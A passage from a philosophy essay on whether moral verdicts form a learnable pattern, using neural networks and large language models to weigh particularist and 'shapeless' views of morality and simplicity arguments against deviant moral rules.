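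In a later paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. He suggests that such standards can describe how cases resemble one another. For example, "it was in self-defence" might count in an act's favour without settling the verdict. A network could respond to many standards of this kind even if nobody had programmed them into it. Guarini also doubts that Dancy's view can explain why some analogies are closer than others.

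These networks are tiny by current standards, and Guarini chose both the cases and the verdicts. The networks show that learning from moral examples doesn't require stated principles. But a few dozen cases of killing might form a neat pattern even if morality as a whole does not, so they can't show how regular morality is.

Large language models provide more evidence of a pattern. Suppose the verdicts in the ten-feature example followed no pattern. A learner who knew the verdicts on 100 kinds of case would then have an even chance of being right about each new kind, and the chance of getting at least 90 of the next 100 right would be less than one in 10^16. Models handle many new moral cases well, including some of the freshly written scenarios in Kilov and colleagues' tests. Luck cannot plausibly explain this, so the verdicts must have some regularity that the models can exploit.

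Moral verdicts may be only partly regular. If 90% of them follow a pattern and the rest follow none, a learner who masters the pattern and guesses the rest will be right about 95% of the time (90% plus half of the remaining 10%). The irregular cases could well be the ones on which people most want advice.

The models' success does not refute McDowell either. His outsider makes no attempt to understand what a community cares about, whereas a language model has learned from sermons, novels and family quarrels in which people explain what they care about. A fairer test would be to train a network on neutral descriptions of acts, each with the community's verdict, and on no other moral writing.

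Ramírez Calle's *Different Ways to Follow Rules?* helps to show what success in that test would mean. McDowell may be claiming that nobody without moral concerns would think of grouping these acts together, or that the acts have no non-moral feature in common even after someone has grouped them. A successful network would be evidence against the second claim. It would not be evidence against the first, because people with moral concerns supplied the verdicts. Ramírez Calle compares someone who applies a moral word without seeing its point to a child who sticks red labels on square things because he has been told to.

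### A pattern in morality or in people's verdicts

A model trained only on the writings of slave-owning Quakers might accurately predict which sales of slaves those Quakers would accept. Its success would be evidence of a pattern in their verdicts, though many of those verdicts were wrong. Similarly, when a tester marks the answers of today's models against human judgements, the models' success is evidence of a pattern in those judgements.

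The argument from learning has the same limit. It begins with how people judge new cases, so it supports only a pattern in what they call wrong. To conclude that what *is* wrong also forms a pattern, we need to add that people are mostly right, or would be after enough reflection. This assumption is easier to accept for someone who thinks moral truth depends on human responses than for someone who thinks a whole society can be deeply mistaken.

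The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argued in 2025 that how well models can do in ethics depends on whether moral truths are systematic, meaning that they fit together and support one another. If a model's training data includes a claim that Lyon is in Spain, the model can correct the error from thousands of other statements about France. Queloz thinks that truths about values and what to do are largely unsystematic. If so, a model can't use what else it has learned to correct its moral errors or fill the gaps, and people should leave less of their practical thinking to it.

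Moral truths might support one another even if they are shapeless, meaning that nobody could state in non-moral terms what wrong acts have in common. Benjamin Lay's campaign against slavery suggests that they sometimes do, since he argued from religious commitments that other Quakers already had. A model trained on their writings could in principle have detected the conflict between those commitments and slavery. But there may be no such argument to settle whether a man should report his brother to the police, because loyalty and justice can conflict without any further truth about which matters more. Queloz's worry therefore seems stronger for dilemmas than for injustices that conflict with a society's own principles.

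### How the answer affects the case against deviant rules

If wrong acts share a fairly simple non-moral pattern, a learner can find it from a finite number of cases and has no reason to add a cut-off at a million people. Simplicity then favours the right rule, as it did when wrong* needed 20 more bits to describe than wrong. Wrongness is also more likely to be natural by Lewis's measure, which makes it a better candidate for what the word "wrong" refers to.

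If correct moral verdicts follow no pattern, simplicity can favour the sceptic's rule. The eleven features gave 2,048 kinds of case, half of them involving a million people or more. If the correct verdicts on those 1,024 kinds of large act follow no pattern and can't be worked out from the verdicts on smaller acts, writing them out would take 1,024 bits. Wrong* replaces all of them with "wrong* if illegal", which might take 24 bits. The deviant rule would then be 1,000 bits shorter than the correct one, so a learner who started with only these eleven features and preferred short descriptions would initially favour the deviant rule by 2^1000 to one. Ben's 400 verdicts wouldn't change those odds, because they are all on smaller acts.

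The sceptic gets this result only if the correct verdicts are shapeless and also change irregularly with the number of people affected. If that number made no difference to which acts are wrong, the correct rule could reuse its verdicts on acts that affect few people for acts that affect many. It would then still be shorter than wrong*, however irregular those verdicts were.

The ordinary rule may also be simple for Ben, however complicated it looks in non-moral terms, if human nature and upbringing make "cruel" and "wrong" basic terms for him. Whether "wrong" is basic for a language model depends on what it has learned from human writing. A model that relied on simpler non-moral terms might learn most of the verdicts but get the exceptions wrong.

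Random sampling works whether or not moral verdicts form a pattern, because the 3/n bound does not depend on one. But if morality is shapeless, the tester can no longer treat an irregular record as a sign of a deviant rule. Suppose she has two lists of verdicts on acts described in non-moral terms, one from a wise judge and one from someone with a perverse rule. Both lists may look equally arbitrary to an outsider, and she will have to use her own moral judgement, case by case, to tell them apart.
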